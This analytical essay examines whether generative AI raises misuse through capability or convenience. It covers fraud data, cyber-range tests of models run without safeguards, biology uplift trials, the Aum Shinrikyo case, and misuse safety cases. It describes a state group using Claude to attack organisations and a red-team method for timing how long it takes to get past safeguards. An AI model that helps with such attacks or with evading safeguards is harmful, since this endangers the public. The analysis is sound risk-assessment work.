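*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on five workshops held between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 experts in areas such as scams, child safety and violent extremism. Participants in every area worried that AI had made harmful content easier to produce, and possible for more kinds of people to produce. One scam expert said that fraud now took less skill and cost less. Another imagined people who had never committed fraud deciding to try it because it was so easy.

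The experts and the forum study disagree less than they first seem to. The experts were talking more about fraud and harmful content than about hacking, and Hughes and colleagues also found that AI helped with bulk fraud. The experts could also see the volume of abuse more clearly than the number of people behind it. Kelley and colleagues describe how a scammer who once messaged a few people by hand can now supervise chatbots that message many more. To someone reviewing complaints, that would look much like many new scammers.

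The comment about people who had never committed fraud was a prediction, and only one workshop was about scams. The participants also met in Google's offices, with researchers who mostly worked for Google, to discuss the effects of AI, which may have encouraged them to attribute changes to AI. Their testimony is good evidence that AI made fraud easier, but it doesn't show how many people committed fraud for the first time as a result.

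Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, tried to measure generative AI's effect on cybercrime directly. They counted the internet addresses that people reported each week to AbuseIPDB, a public blacklist, from January 2022 to October 2023. They fitted one trend to the weeks before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and another to the weeks after. At the release, the weekly count jumped by 1.12 million (95% confidence interval 625,000 to 1.61 million), or about a quarter. Reports of cryptocurrency scams on another site, Chainabuse, rose by about 720 a week.

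The jumps are statistically significant, but there are good reasons to doubt that ChatGPT caused them. Luu and Samuel did not compare them with a series that ChatGPT should have left unchanged, so anything else that changed at about the same time could be responsible. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed less than three weeks earlier, which may have prompted both new scams and more reports of old ones. They controlled for the price of Bitcoin, but that would not capture such a change in attention. More people may also have started reporting to the two sites. In addition, a blacklisted address does not necessarily indicate a successful attack, or even a new attacker.

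The timing is also suspicious. A jump at ChatGPT's release would mean that criminals found a use for it almost at once, but forum discussion of how to get round its restrictions grew only after a few months.

Luu and Samuel also understate how much of the jump later faded. After the release, the trend in reported addresses was 16,670 a week lower than before. They call this trivial beside a jump of 1.12 million, but it accumulates, and by the end of the data, 11 months later, it had cancelled about 70% of the jump. The change in trend is too uncertain to rely on, which also makes it uncertain whether the increase lasted. Luu and Samuel say that their results should be treated with caution as evidence of cause.

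AI companies can see misuse that never appears on a forum or a blacklist. Google reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers who used its Gemini models had become more productive but had not developed novel capabilities. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own users in October 2025.

A month later, Anthropic described a more ambitious case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did most of the work, but only a few of the attacks succeeded. Hughes and colleagues point out that even here the AI was mainly coordinating common open-source tools so the group could work on a larger scale. The operators were professionals, and Claude mostly provided them with extra labour.

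Each of these reports covers only the misuse that a company detected in its own models, and outsiders usually can't check the data. The company may want to seem vigilant, but it also has an interest in not making its product sound too dangerous. The reports are also more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

### A network that earlier models could not break into

The best evidence for capability comes from tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that evaluates advanced models. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model can get through them without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, a small and weakly defended network.

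AISI then built harder ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports results on the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The results could still be partly luck, but a model that succeeded less than about 78% of the time would have had under a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

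The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such requests, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A real intruder has to get in first and then avoid being noticed and thrown out. The mistake can't explain the difference between the models if they all started with the same access, but it may have made the network easier to attack than it was meant to be.

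Even so, this is close to a pure test of capability. The newer models could do something that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't do in any attempt, though they were no easier to find or use. Making GPT-5.6 Sol more convenient would not have made up the difference. The result was also part of a trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Models released since February have improved faster still.

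Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That seems sensible, but it is much harder to predict how much crime will increase. Attackers who want to avoid work do not need to break into a well-defended network while there are plenty of badly defended ones. The new ability matters most when an attacker wants one particular target, as when a government spies on a defence company or a gang extorts a hospital.

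### When capability becomes convenience

The test also raises a serious objection to the contrast between convenience and capability, because the same model, on the same task, seems to provide both. A skilled team could perhaps have broken into Zero Energy with weeks of work, so a model that does it overnight for $168 is a convenience for them. The model gives a person with no training an ability that they did not have.

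If the years of training that the model saves the novice count only as friction, then so does nearly every human limit, and the word "capability" describes almost nothing. Chatbots that only gave advice made this problem less acute, because the user still had to carry out the work and usually got stuck. An agent that completes the task removes the need for both skill and labour.

In a special case of Allodi and colleagues' model, the cost of a new exploit falls to zero compared with what it earns, and attackers no longer have a reason to wait before using it. The "all-powerful" attacker of old security textbooks, who uses every available vulnerability, then becomes realistic. Mass attackers have been selective because new exploits take effort, and cheap AI agents could remove that constraint.

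Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 100,000 unskilled people have a passing wish to break into some company and would spend an average of five hours on it, while 500 skilled people would spend an average of 200. Without AI, the job takes a skilled person 300 hours, and an unskilled person would need 2,000 hours of training first. With an AI agent, it takes anyone one hour. Half of all attempts succeed, regardless of the attacker's skill or use of AI, and the hours people are willing to spend again follow an exponential distribution.

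| Expected successes | 100,000 unskilled people | 500 skilled people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 56 |
| Agent, one hour of effort | 40,900 | 249 |
| Agent, with an obstacle that adds 20 hours | 750 | 225 |

The agent multiplies the skilled group's successes by about four and creates a much larger group of unskilled attackers. An obstacle that takes 20 hours to overcome then removes about 98% of the unskilled group's successes but only about 10% of the skilled group's. Before the agent existed, the same obstacle would have made no difference to the unskilled group, since none of them were trying. Greater capability can therefore make convenience matter more, because once a model can do the job, the number of people who use it for harm depends largely on how much effort it still takes.

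These numbers are illustrative, and the exponential assumption again overstates the effect of friction. Real newcomers would also differ in how well they chose targets and avoided arrest. But whatever the true numbers, no amount of convenience could have produced these break-ins before some model was able to carry them out.

The contrast is therefore still useful, but only when applied to a particular person at a particular time. The test is whether that person could already have done the harm with a realistic amount of effort. Most casual offenders could not have breached a hardened network, so a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would give them a new capability, while it would mostly save a professional gang wages. Once both have access to such a model, further changes in price, safeguards or ease of use affect only convenience for everyone.

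How long the strongest abilities stay out of general reach depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up, because developers can restrict who uses a closed model's full abilities but not an open one's. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can use the same abilities without comparable safeguards. But AISI cautions that these results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that began in April 2026.

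Hughes and colleagues describe an extreme version of this future, in which software replaces a whole criminal gang and its owner collects the income. They saw only early signs of it by July 2026. But their data end before AISI's latest results, so we can't learn from the forums what criminals would do with a model that reliably completes the task.

Breaking in is also only one part of making money from crime. A thief still has to find a victim worth robbing, get paid, and launder the proceeds. According to Hughes and colleagues, this business side had long mattered more to success than technical skill. In 2026, people on the forums commonly complained that they had finished an AI-assisted project but could not find a way to make money from it.

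## Is biological misuse limited by capability?

An AI agent can break into a network from start to finish because the whole job happens on computers. Making a biological weapon also takes physical work in a laboratory, where someone has to handle living material and notice when something has gone wrong. A chatbot can describe that work but can't do it. Biological weapons are therefore the harm that convenience alone is least likely to make common.

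### Skills that are hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that written instructions do not convey. A recipe can tell a cook to knead dough until it feels elastic, but the cook learns what that means by kneading. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that assessments of biological threats pay too much attention to information and too little to tacit knowledge.

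Her main example is a weapon that one Soviet institute designed and a factory in Kazakhstan had to produce. The factory received samples and extensive written protocols, but its staff could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of experiments, and the factory needed five years in all to achieve production.

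Some of this knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not realise that a habit of theirs is essential. Some exists only in a team and is lost when the team splits up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that even error-free instructions from an AI model would not supply either kind, and that a novice could not tell whether the instructions contained errors.

However, the Soviet factory was trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, which is harder than what a terrorist might attempt. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They argue that some dangerous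 work needs only the basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022.

Revill and Jefferson take a position in between, arguing that information technology has already weakened parts of the tacit knowledge barrier. The two sides mostly disagree about which skills a harmful project would need, and nobody can settle that in public without describing the project. The record of past attempts is therefore especially useful.

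### A rich cult that failed

If a lack of capability prevents biological attacks, even a group with a strong motive, plenty of money and several years to work should usually fail. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had all three. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes an organisation that had about 10,000 members in Japan, owned about two dozen properties and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. The cult attempted several biological attacks between 1990 and 1993, and apparently harmed nobody.

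The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews with former leaders of the cult. At the report's launch, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that this sort of biology takes a "hands-on feel". According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he pointed out that the programme's head had trained in a different branch of microbiology from the one the work required.

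The cult was also badly run. Its leaders exaggerated their progress to please its founder, Shoko Asahara. They once released large amounts of material even though their own tests had shown no effect. In 1990 they dismantled their weapons facilities because they wrongly thought the police were about to raid them. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) argues that a paranoid and fantasy-prone group is poorly suited to careful science. Bleek thinks bungling explains the failure about as well as the difficulty of the task does, and that a later group may be less inept.

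The cult's chemical programme helps to separate these explanations, because it shared the biological programme's founder, funding and many of its faults. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development*, found that fantastical thinking and capricious leadership held back the cult's chemical and nuclear projects too. But the cult still made a nerve agent, and its attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed about 20 people and injured thousands. Bad management alone therefore can't explain why the biological programme failed. Danzig attributes the difference to biology requiring more practical experience, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. That is plausible, but this is a single comparison, and the cult may just have had better chemists than biologists.

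The chemical attacks also show why the cult's failure with biological weapons is limited comfort. When biology proved too hard, the cult switched to chemical weapons. As with suicide methods, this substitution probably saved lives if the first choice would have been deadlier, but it still ended in mass murder. Danzig and colleagues stress the cult's persistence. In a passage that Fox News quotes, they say that trial and error takes time and exposes a group to disruption, but that other terrorists are likely to succeed as Aum did. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that terrorists need days to make conventional bombs, weeks for chemical weapons, months for biological weapons and years for nuclear weapons. For biological weapons, that is a much lower barrier than Aum's own record suggests.

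According to Bleek, Asahara instead decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. If those warnings did attract the cult to biological weapons, they were an attention hazard that happened to steer it towards a weapon it could not make.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Aum's failure shows that motive and money were not enough in the 1990s, but not whether AI now supplies what was missing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of that question, a randomised trial. The few earlier trials of hands-on laboratory work were either short or had ten or fewer participants.

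Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals should have had little effect on the result.

For eight weeks, participants came to a laboratory for four hours each weekday. They worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, so they had to work out what to do and which supplies to use. They could repeat a task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

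The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With AI, compared with the internet alone | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% | ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% against 55.3% | just short of statistical significance |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% against 62.5% | statistically significant |
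| Time to success at growing cells | about six days less | statistically significant |
| Success at a typical task, all tasks pooled | 1.42 times as likely | 0.74 to 2.62 times |
| Progress through the steps of each task | ahead at 21 of 22 steps | 81% to 96% probability of a benefit, depending on the task |

The first row represents four people who finished with AI and five who finished without it. With so few completions, the trial can't rule out a real benefit or handicap from AI. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the rate with AI could have been anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of people would finish without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

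The pooled estimate is more precise because it uses all five tasks. It suggests that the gain is modest and unlikely to exceed 2.6-fold. But Hong and colleagues turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned comparison.

AI helped more clearly in the early stages. People who had it were more likely to start a task, submitted their first requests for materials sooner and needed fewer attempts to grow cells. The six-day figure counts anyone who never succeeded as having taken the whole trial, so part of the gain comes from more people succeeding and the rest from people succeeding sooner.

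AI therefore seems to have reduced friction by saving time and preventing failed attempts, though the reduction was modest, since the two groups reported similar effort and frustration. The trial did not show that AI raised the chance of completing the whole project.

The trial was also a poor test of how much friction matters, because participants received hourly pay and attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Someone working unpaid and in secret might give up at a step that these participants struggled through, so an easier start could matter more for that person than it did in the trial.

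In both groups, more than nine in ten participants failed, even though Hong and colleagues gave them a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up. This supports the view that capability is a serious barrier. However, 55% of the participants without AI grew cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone do a task evidently conveys some of what written instructions leave out, which supports Revill and Jefferson's view that the barrier is partly eroding.

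### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Novices might have failed because they lacked practical skill or because the AI models gave them bad advice. The difference matters for predicting how much newer models will help novices, since a better model can improve its advice more easily than it can make up for a lack of practical skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They focused on a planning step in the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got far enough to request materials, and Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But many had requested several options at once and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 began their last attempt with a workable plan, and 12 of them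 succeeded.

The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), compared with the 12 out of 56 (21%) implied by the original figures. Many of the failures that had looked like a lack of practical skill were planning mistakes. The 41% may overstate how well everyone else would have done at this stage, because the people who got the plan right were probably more able or more careful than the rest.

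Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and handle badly worded questions better. This is good evidence that the trial's result is already out of date, but it concerns only the quality of advice. It would take a new trial to find out how many more novices would finish the laboratory work with a 2026 model.

Novices gained much more from AI when the whole task was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four problem sets the experts tried. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could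 not ask colleagues, so their scores may understate their ability.

Both studies used largely the same generation of models, so better AI can't explain why the gain was so much larger on the computer. The difference is probably mostly due to the work itself, since a novice answering a written question only has to choose an answer, while a novice in the laboratory also has to carry it out. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, though, because one measures accuracy and the other the chance of completing a task.

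Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models. The researchers conclude that a growing number of people have enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse. Their results support this conclusion about knowledge, but the laboratory trial is a reason to doubt that the number of people who could act on that knowledge has grown as quickly.

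Automation could narrow that gap. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the equipment. The user needs less practical skill because the laboratory's builders have already supplied much of it. Humans still prepared materials and dealt with breakdowns, and the demonstrations covered only experiments on DNA and similar molecules. Turner notes that the work does not show that a novice could do anything dangerous. But if such laboratories become common and accept requests from strangers, access to them will matter more than manual skill.

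### When a few people matter most

Most recorded misuse, such as deepfakes and attacks for hire, is by casual users. In biology, a few determined people could account for most of the expected harm, and they may not appear in the records. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their country while asking its Claude models for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Some of these users may have been researchers in countries where Claude isn't available. Even if all five had meant harm, we could infer little about the risk from their number without knowing how skilled and persistent they were.

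The absence of attacks can't settle the question either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack that kills a million people happens once a century on average, and that AI doubles the rate. Expected deaths would rise from 10,000 to 20,000 a year, but the chance of five years without an attack would fall only from 95% to 90%. Five years without an attack would therefore be little evidence that AI hadn't doubled the danger.

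A lack of motive also limits biological attacks. Hundreds of thousands of people have basic laboratory skills, and almost none of them use those skills to hurt anyone. An attacker needs both motive and skill. If one person in ten million has the motive and a million people have the skill, the expected number with both is 0.1. If AI raises the number of skilled people to ten million, the expected number with both rises to one, even though nobody has become more violent. This calculation assumes that motive and skill are unrelated, which may be wrong. Years of training may put off people who want to do harm, but a strong motive can also lead someone to get trained.

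Forecasters expect the danger to grow less than novices' skill. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold gain from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That would follow if novices like those in the trial accounted for a quarter of the risk and the rest did not change. The forecasters may also have considered the obstacles that remain after the laboratory work. Their prediction is a judgment about an event with almost no precedents.

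Trained people may be the more urgent concern, since they already have some of the tacit knowledge and can better spot bad advice. In an essay for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the novice trial notes that the trial directly addressed only one kind of threat. It is harder to study whether AI helps teams of experts, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. For a trained person, AI may mostly offer convenience by saving time, but it could save years.

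People can use the argument from rare attackers to justify almost any restriction if neither low counts of misuse nor years without an attack can count as evidence against it. The argument is most convincing alongside separate evidence that a tool makes a dangerous project more likely to succeed. For novices in the laboratory, that evidence was weak in 2025 and is probably stronger now.

Convenience could still matter by enlarging the small group of serious attackers. Attackers become determined over time. Aum, for example, began as a yoga school and moved gradually from concealing a death to murder and then to attacks on the public. Early success might encourage someone with a vague interest to continue, whereas weeks of confusion at the start would discourage most people. In the trial, AI helped novices most at this early stage. If twice as many people get through the first steps and their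 chances of succeeding after that stay the same, the number of successful attacks doubles.

People who start only because it has become easy are probably less skilled and less patient than those who would have started anyway, so they are less likely to complete the later steps. There is a hint of this in the trial, where the group with AI was ahead at every step of the DNA task except the last. Making the first steps easier should therefore increase the number of beginners more than the number of successful attackers. But for a weapon that could kill a great many people, even a small increase in successful attackers could outweigh a large amount of ordinary misuse.

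## Do uplift assessments measure the right thing?

The laboratory trial with 153 novices was an uplift assessment, a test that AI companies and governments use to judge how much a model would help someone do harm. Researchers have to choose a threat, such as a novice making a known virus, and a baseline, usually what the same people could do without the model. They also decide who takes part and what counts as success.

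*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers specify the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the alternative. It also recommends dropping the term "human uplift study", because "uplift" implies that the model helps, which can bias how researchers design and report their work. That concern seems reasonable, since slightly fewer people in the novice trial finished with AI than without it.

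Keeping AI away from the comparison group is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI, and that participants may use a chatbot after hours or share tips. Hong and colleagues blocked AI models, email and messaging apps on the study's laptops. Four of the 76 people in their comparison group still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

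### Compared with what?

Assessors insist on a baseline largely because of a debate about open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that assessors should look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing technology allows. A model that repeats what anyone can read on Wikipedia adds little risk by this measure, even if its answers look alarming.

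Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step framework for assessing the risk a model adds. An assessor identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model. The assessor then presents evidence of added risk, considers how easy it is to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. They checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but can't establish an added risk on its own.

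They also worked through two cases. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated detection of software vulnerabilities, partly because they knew of no attacker who had used one successfully. That was in early 2024, and AI models have become far better at hacking since. For sexual deepfakes, they found a clear added risk. People had long been able to make such images in Photoshop, but an open model that someone has already adapted to a particular person is much easier for a nonexpert to use.

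The deepfake case shows that marginal risk can include convenience if the assessor asks what people would do without the model, not only what they could do. Most trials test only what people could do.

The date of the baseline matters too. Suppose each of ten successive models makes a project 20% more likely to succeed than the model before it. No single comparison between successive models would look alarming, but the tenth model would make success about six times as likely as it was before the first. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it becomes harder to recreate as AI spreads into ordinary software.

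### What a trial holds fixed

In the novice trial, the researchers gave participants a goal, a laboratory, hourly pay and a four-hour lesson in using AI. A real attacker would have to think of the act, learn that the tool could help, begin without being asked and keep going without pay. In the simple model of misuse, a trial measures the chance that an attempt succeeds and perhaps some of the effort it takes. It holds fixed the number of people with a motive, the share who know of the means and, mostly, the share willing to make the effort.

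A trial of this kind would have missed the Grok surge, because a comparison group with internet access could have used nudification sites and done at least as well.

People also decide whether to start based on how much they expect a tool to help, which may differ from how much it does. Between the second and eighth weeks of the novice trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had. If people who haven't used AI for such work generally overrate it, its reputation could lead more of them to start than its performance would justify. Most would presumably fail, but a trial that recruits its own participants can't measure how many more people would start.

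Drop-out is easier to observe, but pay affects it. Even with hourly pay, 25 of the 153 participants in the novice trial left early or missed too many sessions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that incentives may dramatically affect how participants perform. High pay is the cautious choice for assessing what a persistent person could achieve, but it makes the trial a poor guide to how many people would persist.

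### A model that counts effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the main attempt to include attackers' effort in the calculation. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Theirs concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards. They assess whether getting around the safeguards would take so long that most attackers would give up.

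The attackers in the model are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where

- a is the number of attempts a year;
- D is the expected damage from one success;
- p(t), the time-cost curve, is the chance of success for someone who spends time t;
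- f(t) is the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend.

The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. The developer works out R for a world without the assistant, for the assistant without safeguards and for the assistant with them. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. (The printed formula for the world without the assistant contains the curve for the unsafeguarded one, but the definitions imply that this is a slip.)

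To measure how much time the safeguards add, the developer hires a red team to try to break through them. Experts write harmful requests that represent the stages of a real project. Red-team members then try to get useful answers using any wording they like, and the developer scores each answer from 0 to 1 against what the model would have given without safeguards. This produces a curve for each member showing requests fulfilled against hours spent.

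When a red-team account would have been banned, the developer adds a time penalty instead, because a real ban would interrupt the search for weaknesses. The penalty is based on how long a separate team needs to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

Time spent getting round safeguards delays an attacker's progress. Clymer and colleagues suppose that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. If a project needs 60 answers, an attacker with the unsafeguarded model would have them all after 20 days. If getting round the safeguards for those 60 requests takes another 40 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 60 as they would otherwise have had on day 20, and anyone who would have given up before day 60 is no longer a threat.

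An example shows how the parts combine. Apart from the two-week minimum, its numbers are invented. Suppose that an attempt has no chance of success until the person has spent 52 weeks on it without AI, 12 weeks with an unsafeguarded model or 32 weeks with a safeguarded one, and a 10% chance after that. Suppose also that the time people will spend beyond the first two weeks follows an exponential distribution. The table gives the expected number of successes per 1,000 attempts, for three guesses at the average extra time:

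| | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.0004 | 0.19 | 4.4 |
| Model without safeguards | 8.2 | 28.7 | 53.5 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.055 | 2.35 | 15.3 |
| Uplift that remains with safeguards | 0.055 | 2.16 | 10.9 |

With an average of eight weeks, the safeguards remove about 92% of the uplift, though a determined person can still get past them. This kind of estimate improves on a trial that measures only whether participants succeeded, because the developer can use it to value a safeguard that only slows attackers down.

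But the answer depends heavily on how patient attackers are. The table's highest guess at their patience is four times the lowest, and it makes the remaining uplift about 200 times as large. The exponential distribution exaggerates this sensitivity, but nobody knows by how much.

In the safety case, the willingness distribution comes from surveying threat experts, who have very little evidence to draw on. Few novices have ever spent weeks trying to cause a catastrophe, and those who gave up early have mostly left no record. Clymer and colleagues call their approach a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is generally still better than no model. They suggest choosing cautious values, while warning that too much caution would raise false alarms. That is sensible advice, but the range in the table is so wide that the choice of a cautious value largely decides the result.

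The model also leaves out the effect of convenience on how many people try. It assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, and the assistant can change risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The model therefore omits attempts that happen because an assistant suggested the idea or made a vague wish seem achievable. If an assistant tripled the number of attempts in the example, from 1,000 to 3,000, the remaining uplift in the middle column would rise from about 2.2 successes to 6.9. A developer could allow for this by choosing a higher number of attempts, but that number would be another guess.

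The model's definition of an attacker also excludes trained scientists and well-funded groups like Aum Shinrikyo. The two-week minimum excludes nearly all everyday misuse, including deepfakes and attacks for hire. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm.

This is unfortunate because the equations would work at least as well for common harms, where researchers could estimate the willingness distribution from data. They have already observed how many booter customers left when one payment method disappeared, but nobody has comparable observations of novices planning a catastrophe.

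### What company thresholds count

Companies use assessments mainly to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger protection. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* gives a typical example: a model that can guide a novice through developing a biological weapon.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

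The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a series of small improvements can't keep resetting it.

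Other frameworks from 2025 use different tests. In April 2025, OpenAI set its "High" level for biology at meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables novices to create a known threat. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and increasing the damage they could do.

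Taken literally, expected harm includes the number of people who try, and barriers to entry include effort, so both could cover convenience. In practice, capability comes first. The EU code requires companies to define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities, while other measures, such as risk estimates, are optional. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach to misuse, which likewise starts by identifying dangerous capabilities and then restricts access to them.

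Under Anthropic's policy, the effort that misuse requires becomes relevant once a model passes the CB-1 capability threshold. The policy recommends that developers of such a model make a strong argument that it will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The success of that argument depends largely on friction, because developers would probably need to show that people can't easily and reliably get round the safeguards.

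A threshold can depend on more than capability. Another threshold in the same policy, for AI systems that might carry out sabotage, depends partly on how heavily people rely on those systems and what the systems can access. A company could in principle set a similar threshold for misuse, based on the number of users or the level of effort required.

### Anthropic's biology judgements in 2026

Anthropic's recent decisions show how much interpretation a capability threshold requires. The company judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It later judged, again with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 either.

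Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, also places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2. The main reason is that Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

The November assessment of Mythos 5.2 is more revealing because it measured both time and quality. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Teams used the model on demanding scientific tasks, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other). But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were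 new or which technical details mattered.

The estimated time saving had nearly doubled, but the plans remained weak. Because CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace a rare expert, the weak plans counted for more than the time saved. That is probably right for a threshold about novel weapons, since finishing a bad plan quickly achieves little. But it means that a model can become much more convenient to use without crossing the threshold.

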